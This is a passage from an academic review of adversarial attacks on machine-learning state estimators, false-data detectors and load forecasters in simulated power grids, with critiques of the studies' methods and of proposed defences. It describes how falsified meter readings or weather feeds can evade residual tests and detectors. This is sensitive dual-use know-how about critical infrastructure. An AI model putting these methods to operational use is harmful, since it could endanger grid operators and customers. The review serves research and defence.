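$$\max_a \max_j \left|\hat{\theta}_j(z+a) - \hat{\theta}_j(z)\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_a(\hat{x}_a) \le \tau, \quad \|a\|_0 \le L, \quad |a_i| \le \rho\,|z_i|.$$

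The first condition applies the residual test to the altered readings. The number of altered meters, $\|a\|_0$, is capped at $L$, and $\rho$ caps the change to each one as a share of its reading. The paper also prints the first condition in another form, which multiplies the residuals of the unaltered readings by those of the altered ones. This looks like a misprint, but if the program used that form, the attacks were checked against a different test from the one described.

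Liu and Shu's main search method, differential evolution, needs no gradient. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a list of meters and amounts, and makes new candidates by adding the difference between two of them to the best one so far. If only one of the old and new candidates passes the residual test, the method keeps that one. Otherwise, it keeps the one that causes the larger error. Liu and Shu compared differential evolution, which chooses both the meters and the amounts, with sequential least squares programming, a gradient method that needs a fixed set of meters. When they fixed the meters at random for both methods, differential evolution did better.

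The simulated attacker could alter 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the meters on the 9-, 14- and 30-bus grids, and each attack was run on 1,000 sets of readings. An attack succeeded if it caused an error of more than 1 per cent in a voltage magnitude or more than 5 per cent in an angle. With 10 per cent of the meters altered by up to 10 per cent each, about 80 per cent of attacks succeeded. On the 14-bus grid, every attack succeeded, whatever the budget.

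An error of 5 per cent is a low bar for a successful attack. It amounts to half a degree for a 10-degree angle and 0.05 degrees for a 1-degree angle, and the latter would hardly matter to an operator. Estimates from clean readings also missed the 5 per cent limit in 1 to 4 per cent of cases. The residual test did restrain the attacker, however. In one example on the 14-bus grid, the largest injections were mostly around 5 per cent and seldom above 10, even when the attacker was allowed 20.

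On the 30-bus grid, attacks on 20 per cent of the meters did less damage than attacks on 10 per cent, and they became less effective as the permitted change grew. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, so the search must have missed the worst case. Liu and Shu suggest that the larger search space needed more attempts. They describe their fully informed attacker as giving an upper bound on the damage, but because the search is not exact, the reported errors are lower bounds on what such an attacker could do.

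Each attack took at most three seconds on a desktop computer, which is shorter than many SCADA cycles. A few meters appeared repeatedly in the attacks, and Liu and Shu propose that utilities protect those first.

### Surrogates and transfer on a distribution feeder

Few attackers would know an estimator's weights, so Afrin and Ardakanian tested a black-box attack. The attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to a surrogate model and feeds the resulting readings to the real estimator.

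Their test grid was a 33-bus distribution feeder, with a low-voltage network of 55 household loads attached to each bus except the first. The loads came from a year of 15-minute data on 390 American apartments. The estimator's 210 inputs were the real and reactive power of each phase at 32 buses, summed from smart-meter readings, and the voltage magnitudes at six buses with phasor measurement units. It estimated 162 voltage magnitudes and angles at the other 27 buses. The main target was an ensemble that used linear regression to combine the outputs of three deep networks. Afrin and Ardakanian picked it because it had outperformed other learned estimators and because earlier work had found ensembles harder to attack.

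The attacker needs no electrical model, but the threat model assumes that they can read and overwrite every sensor value and see the estimator's output. Afrin and Ardakanian name the utility's data centre as the likely point of entry for a malicious employee or an intruder with a stolen account. Someone with that much access might be able to alter the estimates directly, which would be simpler than computing adversarial readings. The attack makes more sense for an intruder who controls the incoming data but not the program that processes them. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HKD-ACPA*, similarly build a surrogate from only local readings and a model's past outputs, but they target a classifier that locates attacked transmission lines rather than a state estimator.

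Afrin and Ardakanian ran two versions of the attack. The plain version changed every reading by $\varepsilon = 0.11$. The other, which they call Sneaky-FGSM, left unchanged any reading whose variance over a day was below 1 and changed the rest by $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They chose both values so that the residual test would flag at most 5 per cent of the attacked readings. Here $\varepsilon$ is a fixed amount, whereas Liu and Shu set their budgets as a percentage of each reading.

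They also attacked a convolutional-network estimator and a nearest-neighbour estimator, which looks up the past readings most similar to the present ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error over all estimated magnitudes and angles. The ranges cover different surrogates, none the same as the target.

| Estimator | Clean readings | Plain attack | Sneaky-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of deep networks | 0.00003 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.22–0.70 |
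| Nearest neighbours | 0.0008 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.09–0.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.003 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.04–0.05 |

The three estimators' accuracy ranking on clean readings was reversed under attack, and the one that had been most accurate now had by far the largest errors. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the reversal fits the theory that training on nearly noiseless data does not penalise large gradients. It also gives some reason for caution about Bayesian defences, since they too combine several networks. Sneaky-FGSM increased the error of even the nearest-neighbour method more than a hundredfold, although that method has no gradient for an attacker to follow. When the attacker used the ensemble itself as the surrogate, making the attack white-box, the ensemble's error rose to 0.38 with the plain attack and 1.02 with Sneaky-FGSM.

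The ensemble's error depended a good deal on the choice of surrogate. Under Sneaky-FGSM, the error was 0.22 with one convolutional surrogate and 0.70 with another that differed only in its activation function.

### Effects on voltage control

Afrin and Ardakanian then asked whether these errors would mislead an operator about voltage. They allowed voltages within 5 per cent of nominal. The feeder had no voltage regulator at this stage, and a quarter of the test cases fell outside this range. With clean readings, the ensemble correctly identified nearly all of them. Under Sneaky-FGSM with the surrogate used for most experiments, it raised false alarms in 20 per cent of all cases and missed violations in 8 per cent, or a third of the real violations. Its accuracy fell to 71 per cent, below the 75 per cent that a program always answering "no violation" would have scored. With another surrogate,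 its accuracy fell to 36 per cent.

The size of the estimation error was a poor predictor of this damage. The plain attack caused an error of 0.23 in the ensemble with each of two surrogates, but accuracy was 73 per cent with one and 46 per cent with the other. The direction of the error also matters, because an estimate can be badly wrong and still be on the correct side of the limit.

The last test added a tap changer, a device that raises or lowers a transformer's output voltage in steps. The controller changed the tap if the estimated voltage at bus 6 broke the limit. If the residual test flagged a set of readings, the controller used the last estimate that had passed. The simulation covered one day, and the attack started in the second hour.

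Without an attack, the controller changed the tap once, to correct a low voltage in the morning. The plain attack caused 13 needless tap changes and no voltage violations. Sneaky-FGSM caused 74 needless changes and 23 violations. Needless changes wear out the equipment, and the violations mean that the false data could have exposed customers to voltages outside the permitted range.

The experiment therefore traces the error to a physical effect, which few studies of adversarial examples do, but it covers only one simulated day, with one device and one rule. An operator who normally sees one tap change a day would probably notice 74, even though the readings passed the residual test.

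### How strict was the residual test?

Sneaky-FGSM works because the residual test divides each squared residual by a variance. Suppose an attacker changes a reading by 0.3 and the estimated state does not move to fit the change. If the reading's assigned standard deviation is 0.1, the change adds $(0.3/0.1)^2 = 9$ to $J$. If it is 3, the change adds only 0.01. With 210 readings and 162 unknowns, the test has 48 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 65.17 at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Eight such changes to readings with a standard deviation of 0.1 would add 72 and exceed the threshold, while a hundred to readings with a standard deviation of 3 would add only 1. An attacker who leaves the readings with low assigned variances alone can therefore change the others by more.

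The standard test uses the variance of the meter's error. Afrin and Ardakanian instead used the variance of the reading itself over 24 hours, which includes the normal rise and fall of demand. For example, a load might average 40 kW and vary over the day with a standard deviation of 12 kW, while the meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.4 kW. A reading that is 12 kW too high would then add 900 to $J$ with the meter's error variance, but only 1 with the daily variance.

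The threshold of 65.17 is also unreliable, because it comes from the chi-square distribution, which assumes that the variances are those of the errors. If the variances are much too large, clean readings will give values of $J$ far below 48, and the false-alarm rate will be well under the nominal 5 per cent. The finding that at least 95 per cent of attacked readings passed is therefore weak evidence that they would pass a properly calibrated test. The advantage of Sneaky-FGSM over the plain attack may also depend on this choice of variances, because Sneaky-FGSM spares the readings that happened to be steady during the day. A test based on meter errors would be sensitive to different readings.

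The study still has two points in its favour. A utility that relies on pseudo-measurements, whose errors can be nearly as large as the daily variation, would have to assign large variances too. A utility without the equations $h$ cannot run the residual test, so the attacker faces one fewer obstacle than in the simulation.

### Steering the error

The attacks on the feeder pushed some voltage estimates up and others down. An attacker who wanted a particular outcome, such as persistently low voltage, would have to control the direction of these shifts. Afrin and Ardakanian (2024), in *On Brittleness of Data-Driven Distribution System State Estimation to Targeted Attacks*, examined such control on the same feeder and ensemble.

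Afrin and Ardakanian first tried the classic injection $a = Hc$, which shifts a least-squares estimate by exactly $c$, as it did in their least-squares simulation. In the ensemble, the same injection caused errors of no particular size in both directions. They attribute this to the ensemble containing no information about $H$ and transforming the readings nonlinearly.

That explanation is incomplete, because any accurate estimator, whatever its design, returns roughly $x+c$ for readings that fit $x+c$. The scattered errors imply that the ensemble was not accurate for those readings. Perhaps the training data contained few states like $x+c$, or the linear injection did not match the nonlinear feeder closely enough. In either case, the operator still gets a wrong estimate, although the attacker no longer controls the error.

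A second attempt modified the fast gradient sign method. The attacker picks a target state with voltages between 1.03 and 1.04 per unit, where 1 per unit is the nominal voltage, and changes the readings in the direction that brings the model's output closer to this target. With the real model's weights, the attack pushed most estimates above the true voltage. With a surrogate's weights, the errors were again in both directions, so the attack did not transfer, although attacks meant to cause errors of any kind had transferred well.

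Even the white-box version controlled the direction much better than the amount. With $\varepsilon = 0.09$, it pushed estimates to around 1.15 per unit although the target was at most 1.04, because the method always uses its full budget and does not stop at the target. Afrin and Ardakanian left detection for later work, so it remains unknown how many of these estimates would pass a residual test. They also concede that a real attacker may not have white-box access. The two studies suggest that an attacker without the model's weights can more easily make estimates unreliable than move them to specific values.

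### Neural surrogates against least squares

An attacker can use a learned model even when the operator does not. In *DeeBBAA*, Bhattacharjee, Saha and colleagues (2023) attacked a conventional least-squares estimator that uses the full nonlinear equations, on test grids with 39 and 118 buses. Their attacker does not know the network's wiring or line properties, but has past power readings and state estimates for part of the grid and can read and alter live power readings there. The attacker uses the past data to train a small neural network to imitate the estimator in that region.

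If $G$ is the matrix of the surrogate's gradients at the current readings, a small change $\delta$ to the readings moves the surrogate's output by about $G\delta$. The attacker chooses the $\delta$ that makes $G\delta$ as large as possible while keeping the length of $\delta$ below a budget. The solution is the direction to which the surrogate is most sensitive, the leading singular vector of $G$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find it with a convex optimisation program, although standard linear algebra gives an exact solution.

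Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained the surrogate on states simulated from Australian load data and ran the attacks on states simulated from New York load data, so the attacker had no advantage from seeing the same days. They set the thresholds of the residual tests using clean simulated readings, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. In nearly all settings, at least 90 per cent of attacks passed the tests. The exceptions were attacks with the largest budget on the 39-bus grid, of which the tests caught up to about 40 per cent. The researchers also tried the attacks on several classifiers that flag false data, a separate defence with its own literature.

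The reason so many attacks passed is unclear. For a least-squares estimator, altered readings pass only if they lie close to readings that some real state would produce, and the optimisation does not require this. The chi-square test sums squared residuals, which cannot cancel, and this counts against Bhattacharjee and colleagues' suggestion that positive and negative changes balance each other. The surrogate may have learned enough of the physics from its training data to favour consistent changes, but the experiments do not test that.

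The size of the errors also raises doubt about whether the attack would go undetected in practice. When the attacked buses were neighbours, the median error reached 0.1 per unit in voltage magnitude and more than 2 degrees in angle. When they were scattered over the 39-bus grid, the median error in magnitude exceeded 1 per unit in some settings. An error that large puts the estimated voltage at about zero or about twice the nominal value, in a grid that normally stays within a few per cent of nominal. The attack passed the tests in the simulation, but no operator would believe such an estimate, and a simple check on the range of the estimates would reject it.

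More recent attacks require the false state to be believable. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) uses such attacks to test an estimator with physical equations built into its training. The attacker maximises the errors in voltage and angle within a limited zone of the grid, but the altered values must satisfy power balance and operating limits. A stricter version of the attack must also reproduce the pattern of residuals that clean readings would leave.

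Matching the residuals matters because unusually small residuals can also reveal an attack. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) examines three attacks in which a neural network replaces the whole set of readings with an invented one. Each network had learned to reconstruct past readings with as little squared error as possible. Such a network reproduces what it can predict from its input, and each meter's random error is mostly unpredictable, so the invented readings contain too little of it.

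With 48 degrees of freedom, for instance, untampered meters give a $J$ between about 31 and 69 in 95 per cent of cases. They would almost never give a value of 10, but the ordinary test passes it because it flags only large values. On grids with 14 and 118 buses, a test that flagged both unusually large and small values detected up to 99 per cent of the three attacks. The ordinary test, with a similar false-alarm rate, detected at most 5 per cent.

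The defence needs almost no extra computation, because the operator already calculates $J$. But it works only if the operator knows the size of normal residuals, and it applies to attacks that replace the real readings with invented ones. An attacker who adds a small change to the real readings, as in the studies by Liu and Shu, Afrin and Ardakanian, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues, keeps the meters' own noise. Liu, Wu and Liu do not consider adaptive attackers, who could presumably add artificial noise to the invented readings.

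### Errors at genuine operating points

All of these attacks falsify readings, whereas Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, looked for correct inputs that make the model give wrong outputs. The target was a power-flow model, whose task is related to state estimation. It calculates the remaining voltages and powers from exact values of the power at each bus and the voltage at each generator. A graph neural network, whose structure follows the connections of the grid, learned this calculation from 48,600 solved cases on a 14-bus grid.

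Parker placed the neural network and the true power-flow equations in a single optimisation problem and searched for inputs at which their results differed most. Parker kept the inputs within the grid's normal operating ranges and held the loads fixed. The search found errors of up to 0.08 per unit in voltage magnitude and 3.7 per unit in reactive power.

The other search started from a training case and looked for the smallest change that would make the network predict a voltage at or above the lower limit of 0.94 per unit when the true voltage was 0.90 or less. The solver found such a change in 64 of 90 attempts, and most of these changes altered two inputs or fewer. In one case, changing a single generator's voltage by 0.04 per unit was enough. The network's mean squared error was 0.7 on the inputs from both searches combined, compared with 0.0003 on the training data.

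This failure could happen without an attacker. If an operator set those generator voltages, the network would predict acceptable voltage on a grid where it was too low. Many of the failures occurred when generator voltages were near their lower limit, and Parker proposes adding more such cases to the training data. An operator could also catch many of these failures by substituting the network's output into the power-flow equations, as in a residual test. The average violation of power balance was 0.3 for the adversarial inputs, compared with 0.016 for the training data.

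The network may still have been vulnerable in the 26 cases where the attempt failed. The solver searches locally, so it can miss a solution, and it assumes smooth functions, but this network is not smooth. Parker also points out that letting the loads vary would probably reveal larger errors.

### From test grids to control rooms

Simulations on a small grid are enough to show that a state estimator's accuracy on clean data does not establish its robustness, since one counterexample disproves the general claim. In simulations, fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and even a nearest-neighbour method, had negligible error on clean test data but went badly wrong after small changes to their inputs.

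In Liu and Shu's experiments, the 14-bus grid was easier to attack than either the smaller or the larger one, so the results show no trend with size that could be extended to a real network. A fixed percentage also means more meters on a large grid. Ten per cent of the 1,122 meters on the standard 300-bus system is 112 meters, which would be spread over many substations. But a larger grid also gives the attacker more meters and angles to choose from. The attacks by Bhattacharjee and colleagues with the largest budget passed the residual tests more often on the 118-bus grid than on the 39-bus grid, so a larger grid can't be assumed to be safer.

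The simulated data are also more regular than real grid data. Each study generated its training and test readings with the same type of grid model and kept the network topology fixed. In a real grid, lines go out of service, meters drift, and readings arrive late. An estimator in a control room would therefore make larger errors on untampered data, and its operator might have to loosen the residual test to avoid constant false alarms, which would help an attacker. But the attacker's surrogate model would become outdated for the same reasons. Tests on a fixed 33-bus feeder cannot show which effect is stronger.

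The most serious gap is the lack of a full comparison between learned estimators and least squares under the same conditions. An attacker who knows the electrical model can also deceive least squares, and in the linear simulations on the 300-bus system ten altered meters were usually enough. To find out whether a learned estimator makes a grid easier to attack, researchers would have to give both estimators the same readings, let the attacker alter the same meters, apply the same well-calibrated residual test, and compare the largest errors that pass. Liu and Shu attacked only neural networks, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues attacked only least squares. Afrin and Ardakanian ran the classic injection on both, but ran their gradient-based attacks only on the learned estimator.

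## Simulated evasion of false-data detectors

A utility that keeps least squares avoids the weaknesses specific to learned estimators, but an injection of the form $a = Hc$ still passes its residual test. Researchers have therefore proposed a false-data detector as a second check. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* that these detectors are usually software only, so a control centre can install one without new meters.

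The detector checks for readings outside their usual distribution. Liu, Wu and Liu note that a classic injection can push readings outside that range. On simulated grids, a small neural network detects such readings well, and two of the detectors described below classified about 99 per cent of readings correctly. But a neural network used to detect attacks is also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

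### Passing two checks at once

The attacker now needs readings that pass the residual test, that the detector labels normal, and that still corrupt the state estimate. Attacks on images are less restricted, since a pixel can take any value regardless of its neighbours. Power readings depend on one another and, as Zhang and colleagues note, also change gradually. The attacker also has to compute the false readings in time to use them.

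On the earlier line between two buses, the unaltered readings of the two angles and the flow are (0.10, 0.04, 0.06). An attacker who wants to raise the estimate of $\theta_1$ by 0.04 sends (0.14, 0.04, 0.10), which fits a valid state exactly. If a detector flags any flow above 0.08, the attacker can get past it by lowering the flow reading to 0.08, but the flow then no longer equals the difference between the angles. $J$ rises to 5.33, and the residual test raises an alarm at its 5 per cent setting. The attacker could pass both checks by halving the shift in $\theta_1$. With the flow reading still at 0.08, raising the reading of $\theta_2$ by 0.02 also passes both checks and keeps the full error in $\theta_1$, but the attacker then has to control all three meters.

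On a larger grid, the attacker loses considerable freedom. Li and colleagues simulated a grid with 186 flow meters and 118 buses, one of which serves as the reference, leaving 117 unknown angles. If an attacker controls 75 meters, each of the other 111 readings constrains those angles. If none of these constraints are redundant, the attacker can vary the angles in only six independent directions, compared with 75 for someone who controls 75 pixels of an image.

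The grid attacker's task is easier in one respect, because a consistent injection can be any size. Li and colleagues observe that an attacker who only wants to cause a large error need not keep the final readings close to the first attempt.

### Attacks on the detector alone

In 2020, Sayghe, Zhao and Konstantinou attacked a false-data detector in *Evasion Attacks with Adversarial Deep Learning Against Power System State Estimation*. The detector was a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units. They took five-minute load data for eleven regions of New York, assigned one region to each load bus of the 14-bus grid, and calculated the 54 readings that the grid's meters would show. The detector classified normal and attacked readings with almost 99 per cent accuracy.

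The first attack uses the L-BFGS optimisation method to find a small change that produces the wrong label, minimising a weighted sum of the squared size of the change and the network's loss for that label. After 15 iterations, the detector's accuracy was about 20 per cent. The second attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, uses the network's gradients to find the reading that most affects the label, adds a fixed amount to it and repeats. Accuracy fell to 10.8 per cent in the worst case.

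That last figure is doubtful. For the same case, Sayghe and colleagues report a recall of 40 per cent (the share of attacked readings that the detector flags) and a precision of 56 per cent (the share of flagged readings that are really attacked). With these definitions, those values imply an accuracy of at least 31 per cent. The accuracy also varies strangely with the amount added. It was lowest at 0.01, 66 per cent at 0.02, 50 per cent at 0.03 and 88 per cent at 0.2.

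A more basic limitation is that neither attack accounts for the residual test. The L-BFGS version only requires each scaled reading to stay between 0 and 1. The saliency version changes readings one at a time, and the residual test is good at catching such changes. The experiment shows that the detector is fragile, but an operator would also run the residual test, and some of the altered readings would probably fail it.

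### The joint attack

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Adversarial Example and False Data Injection Attacks for State Estimation*, built the residual test into the attack. Their method perturbs the false state and then works out the readings that go with it. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, restate it in formulas. The attacker starts from an injection $Hc$ that the detector flags, and looks for a correction $d$ to the false state that solves

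$$\min_{d}\ \|d\|_2 + \lambda \max\left(\rho_1(\tilde z) - \rho_0(\tilde z),\, 0\right), \qquad \tilde z = z + H(c+d).$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the detector's scores for "attacked" and "normal". The second term is zero once $\rho_0$ exceeds $\rho_1$, and the first keeps the correction $d$ small. Without the first term, $d = -c$ could be a solution, which would cancel the attack. The attacker may only correct states that the original injection already altered, so $d$ requires no additional meters. A search over $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

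For any $d$, the total injection is $H(c+d)$, which leaves the residual unchanged. In a nonlinear network, the attacker replaces $H$ with the Jacobian of $h$ at the false state, and the residual then stays approximately unchanged only if $d$ is small. Tian and colleagues also tried perturbing the readings directly, but this succeeded only where the detector was the sole check.

Two follow-up studies made the attacker's task harder. *Exploring Targeted and Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks via Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) required the attacker to keep the original false values and hide them by altering other states. On the 14- and 118-bus grids, up to 80 per cent of attacks on two states succeeded when the intended errors were small, and altering more states raised the rate. *LESSON* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) attacked detectors that also report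 where the false data are. Such a detector has many outputs, and a change that hides one location can expose another. All four versions of the attack still succeeded every time on the 118-bus grid, and the hardest version succeeded in more than 60 per cent of cases on the 14- and 30-bus grids. Larger original injections were harder to hide because they needed bigger corrections than the attacker's limits allowed.

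The attacker in the joint attack knows the detector's weights, and the attack's success depends heavily on this. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor ran the attack against single detectors with four standard defences, on grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. The detection rate was zero when the attacker had the current weights. They also computed attacks on one base network and tried them on a pool of ten others, which they had made by perturbing the base network's weights and retraining. The pool decided by majority vote and caught up to 94 per cent of the attacks. The attack transferred poorly even though this was a fairly mild black-box test, since all the networks came from the same base network and shared its architecture.

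### Standard defences on the 118-bus grid

Li and colleagues designed a similar attack against their own detector, which had flagged 98.6 per cent of ordinary injections. The attacker follows the gradient in small steps and, after each step, replaces the change with one that is consistent with the grid model. This cut the detection rate to between 1 and 19 per cent. Li and colleagues then tried three defences from image recognition.

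Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, which makes the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Adversarial training adds newly computed attacks to each batch of training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected at several attack step sizes or, for distillation, at several settings of the defence.

| Meters under attack | No defence | Distillation | Adversarial training |
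|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1–4 | 1–39 | 6–15 |
| 80 | 11–19 | 6–58 | 43–47 |
| 85 | 4–7 | 0–49 | 61–64 |
| 90 | 4–13 | 4–42 | 62–69 |

Adversarial training helped most, except when the attacker controlled 75 meters. Li and colleagues reject it as too slow for large systems, since training took 650 seconds instead of 10. That is not much of an obstacle for a grid of this size, though training would take longer on a larger one.

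The benefit of adversarial training is harder to judge, because Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor measured a detection rate of zero for it. Li and colleagues used different networks, data and search methods, and stopped each search after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it had worked. Against the adversarially trained network with 90 meters under attack, the successful perturbations were up to about 14 times as large as without the defence, which suggests that the search had trouble finding them. Some of the attacks counted as detected might have succeeded with a better search.

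The third defence was a separate network trained to tell adversarial injections from ordinary ones, but its training never converged. Li and colleagues explain that adversarial injections are also consistent injections, so they look like the rest. However, an operator only needs to tell false readings of either kind from normal readings.

### Random padding

Li and colleagues' own proposal is to pad the readings with zeros before they enter the network, splitting the zeros at random between the front and the back each time. Four readings padded to six inputs, for example, can sit in three positions. The network trains on padded readings, so it learns to work with every position. Even an attacker who knows the whole scheme can't know which position the next set of readings will take.

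If a perturbation worked in only one position, $m$ readings padded to $P$ inputs would give a detection rate of

$$1 - \frac{1}{P-m+1}.$$

With 186 readings and 196 inputs, this is 91 per cent. In the simulations, padding with one or two zeros raised detection sharply, and further zeros added less. The detection rates did not follow the formula, which Li and colleagues attribute to perturbations that also work in positions other than those the attacker computed them for. Accuracy on ordinary data fell to about 96 per cent.

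The attacker in this test did not adapt to the random padding, so the results measure only how well padding stops an attacker who ignores it. The usual way to attack a randomised model is to average the gradient over its random choices. Here there are only eleven, so an attacker could compute all eleven gradients at each step and look for one injection that works in every position. Li and colleagues did not run such an attack, but they acknowledge that an attacker could get past the defence by optimising over several paddings, though this would take more work and make the injection less effective.

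In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (2023), Riya, Hoque and colleagues extended padding to grids with 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. Small grids have few readings (20 on their 14-bus grid), so padding long enough to be useful is long relative to the data and can hurt accuracy. To counter this, they trained on several padded versions of each example.

Their attacks were weaker than those of Li and colleagues. One added random noise, another added the same noise pattern to a whole set of readings, and the third accumulated Gaussian noise over several rounds. None used the detector's gradient, let alone averaged it over paddings, and none constrained the noise to fit the grid model. The study shows that padded networks can be trained on grids of different sizes, but it adds little evidence about a capable attacker.

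### Changing the detector and the grid

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor propose replacing the pool of networks regularly, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. They compared this with two simpler schemes. Randomising one network's weights detected 80 to 92 per cent of attacks, depending on the grid, and an existing ensemble method detected 72 to 92 per cent.

These rates are not comparable with the zeros for the fixed defences, because the attacker had the current weights of each fixed detector but used only the base network's weights to attack the pool. Someone who obtained all ten networks could look for an injection that misleads six of them, so the defence depends on keeping the current pool secret. The experiments do not measure how well it works against an attacker who has the pool.

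The second part of the proposal alters the grid itself. Some transmission lines carry devices that can change their reactance, which changes the matrix $H$. An injection computed from the old matrix then generally no longer fits, so the residual test may catch it. Used alone, a small change exposed only 2 to 9 per cent of the attacks. A large one exposed more than 99 per cent on the 14-bus grid, but made generation 1.6 per cent more expensive because the lines were no longer at their cheapest settings. A small change combined with a retrained pool also detected more than 99 per cent and raised the cost by 0.1 per cent.

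Here too the attacker used the old grid model and old base network. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor assume that the operator changes the settings every few hours, before an outsider can learn them from the readings. An intruder inside the control centre could presumably look up the settings.

### A detector for grids that change shape

A detector that depends on a grid's layout normally has to be retrained when the grid is rewired. *Transferrable Graphon-Based Detection of Adversarial Samples in Power Grid Networks*, a study by Aboelmagd, Traina and colleagues, mainly from Florida State University, uses a graphon neural network to avoid this. A graphon is a function that gives the strength or probability of a connection between any two points, and it can be used to generate networks of any size with a similar structure. The detector is first trained on small networks, and its weights are then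 transferred to larger ones. The paper is undated but cites work from September 2025.

Aboelmagd and colleagues generated five networks with 600 to 2,000 nodes from a model of the Texas grid. On ordinary false data, the detection rate of their graphon-based detector rose with network size from 86.3 to 98.2 per cent. Under three gradient-based evasion attacks, the rate was 84.4 to 96.5 per cent, a loss of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Decision trees, support vector machines and plain neural networks lost between 9 and 15 points. An ordinary graph neural network lost 1.9 to 3.4 points, so most of the advantage seems to come from using the grid's connections, with a smaller contribution from the graphon.

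The attacks were unusual, however. According to the formulas, each evasion sample is a normal set of readings plus a small perturbation and contains no harmful injection, so missing one might do the operator very little harm. The formulas also don't require the samples to pass the residual test. Aboelmagd and colleagues state that the attacker knows nothing about the detector, yet the attacks need the gradient of a model's loss, and the paper describes no surrogate model for computing it. It is therefore unclear whether the network withstood attacks computed on its own weights or attacks computed on some other model transferred badly.

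False alarms would be a problem even without an attacker. The lowest false-alarm rate on ordinary data was 1.8 per cent, on the largest network. At that rate, a detector that checked a new set of readings every four seconds would raise a false alarm about every four minutes.

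## Simulated attacks on load forecasters and their effect on operation

A load forecaster takes some of its inputs, such as weather data, from outside the utility. It also has no equivalent of the residual test, because no power-flow equations link tomorrow's temperature to tomorrow's demand. An attacker who can alter a weather feed can therefore mislead the forecaster without access to meters or a model of the grid. The damage depends on what the operator does with the wrong forecast, so it is less direct than with a false state estimate.

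### False temperatures in the Swiss forecast

Chen and colleagues used hourly demand for all of Switzerland from January 2015 to May 2017. Demand normally lay between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. They added archived day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities, and set aside a fifth of the data for validation and testing. They trained three forecasters: a feed-forward network, which takes in all past hours at once; a recurrent network, which processes them in sequence; and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that retains information over longer periods.

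The attacker could change only the temperature forecasts, each by at most a set number of degrees, and moved them in small steps along the sign of the gradient. Without the model's weights, the attacker either took the gradient from a surrogate of the same type or estimated it from queries to the real forecaster, raising and lowering one temperature at a time by a small amount $\delta$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i} \approx \frac{f(u+\delta e_i) - f(u-\delta e_i)}{2\delta},$$

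where $e_i$ is 1 for input $i$ and 0 for all others. If the forecast is 8,006 MW with one temperature a degree higher and 7,994 MW with it a degree lower, the gradient is 6 MW per degree. Each step takes two queries per temperature, so 24 hourly values for five cities would need 240. Chen and colleagues think such access is possible where a company such as SAS or Itron sells forecasting as a service.

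With changes of up to 4°F (2.2°C), the MAPE of the three forecasters rose as follows:

| Forecaster | Clean data | Surrogate attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The query attack did more damage in all three cases because its gradients came from the target. On the recurrent network, it did nearly as much damage as a white-box attack. Chen and colleagues trained the surrogate on exactly the same data as the target, which few real attackers would have. They note that a smaller or different data set could make the surrogate attack weaker.

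Changes of 1°F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, and changes of 5°F moved it by more than 1,200 MW. Even a good forecaster would make part of this error, because people use more heating when it is colder and the forecaster should predict more demand when the weather feed is falsely cold. Comparing the attack with a uniform shift of 4°F would show how much of the error comes from excessive sensitivity, but Chen and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Defences based on training can reduce excessive sensitivity, but they can't make a forecast right when the weather data are wrong.

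### Too many plants or too few

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to schedule seven power plants with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. A unit commitment program chose which plants would run the next day to cover the forecast load plus a reserve of 3 per cent. A dispatch program then tried to meet the real load with those plants. If it could not, the operator had to shed load, which means cutting off some customers.

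Suppose the real load will be 8,000 MW. If an attack raises the forecast to 9,000 MW, the operator commits at least 9,270 MW and pays for plants it doesn't need. If the attack lowers the forecast to 7,000 MW, the operator may commit as little as 7,210 MW and end up 790 MW short. Because plants add capacity in large blocks, the operator often commits well over the minimum, and on those days it can still meet the load.

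In three weeks of simulated attacks that raised the forecast, small changes to the temperature inputs mostly added start-up costs, while larger ones sometimes led to a completely different schedule. An hour's operation normally cost about $72,000, and on some days the attacks added four to five times that amount, or roughly a sixth to a fifth of a normal day's cost.

Attacks that lowered the forecast did more serious damage. Over ten weeks, with temperatures altered by up to 4°F, the surrogate attack caused load shedding on 27 per cent of days and the query attack on 31 per cent. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW plant off, and the midday load exceeded the capacity of the running plants.

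The running plants also could not increase their output fast enough to follow the load on 90 per cent of days with the surrogate attack and 86 per cent with the query attack. The query attack produced larger forecast errors and more load shedding, but slightly fewer of these ramp violations. MAPE averages the error over all hours, whereas a ramp violation depends on the change from one hour to the next. A forecast that is 10 per cent too low all day still contains most of the morning rise, while one that is wrong only between five and seven in the morning may miss that rise and have a much lower MAPE.

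### How the simulated grid affects the result

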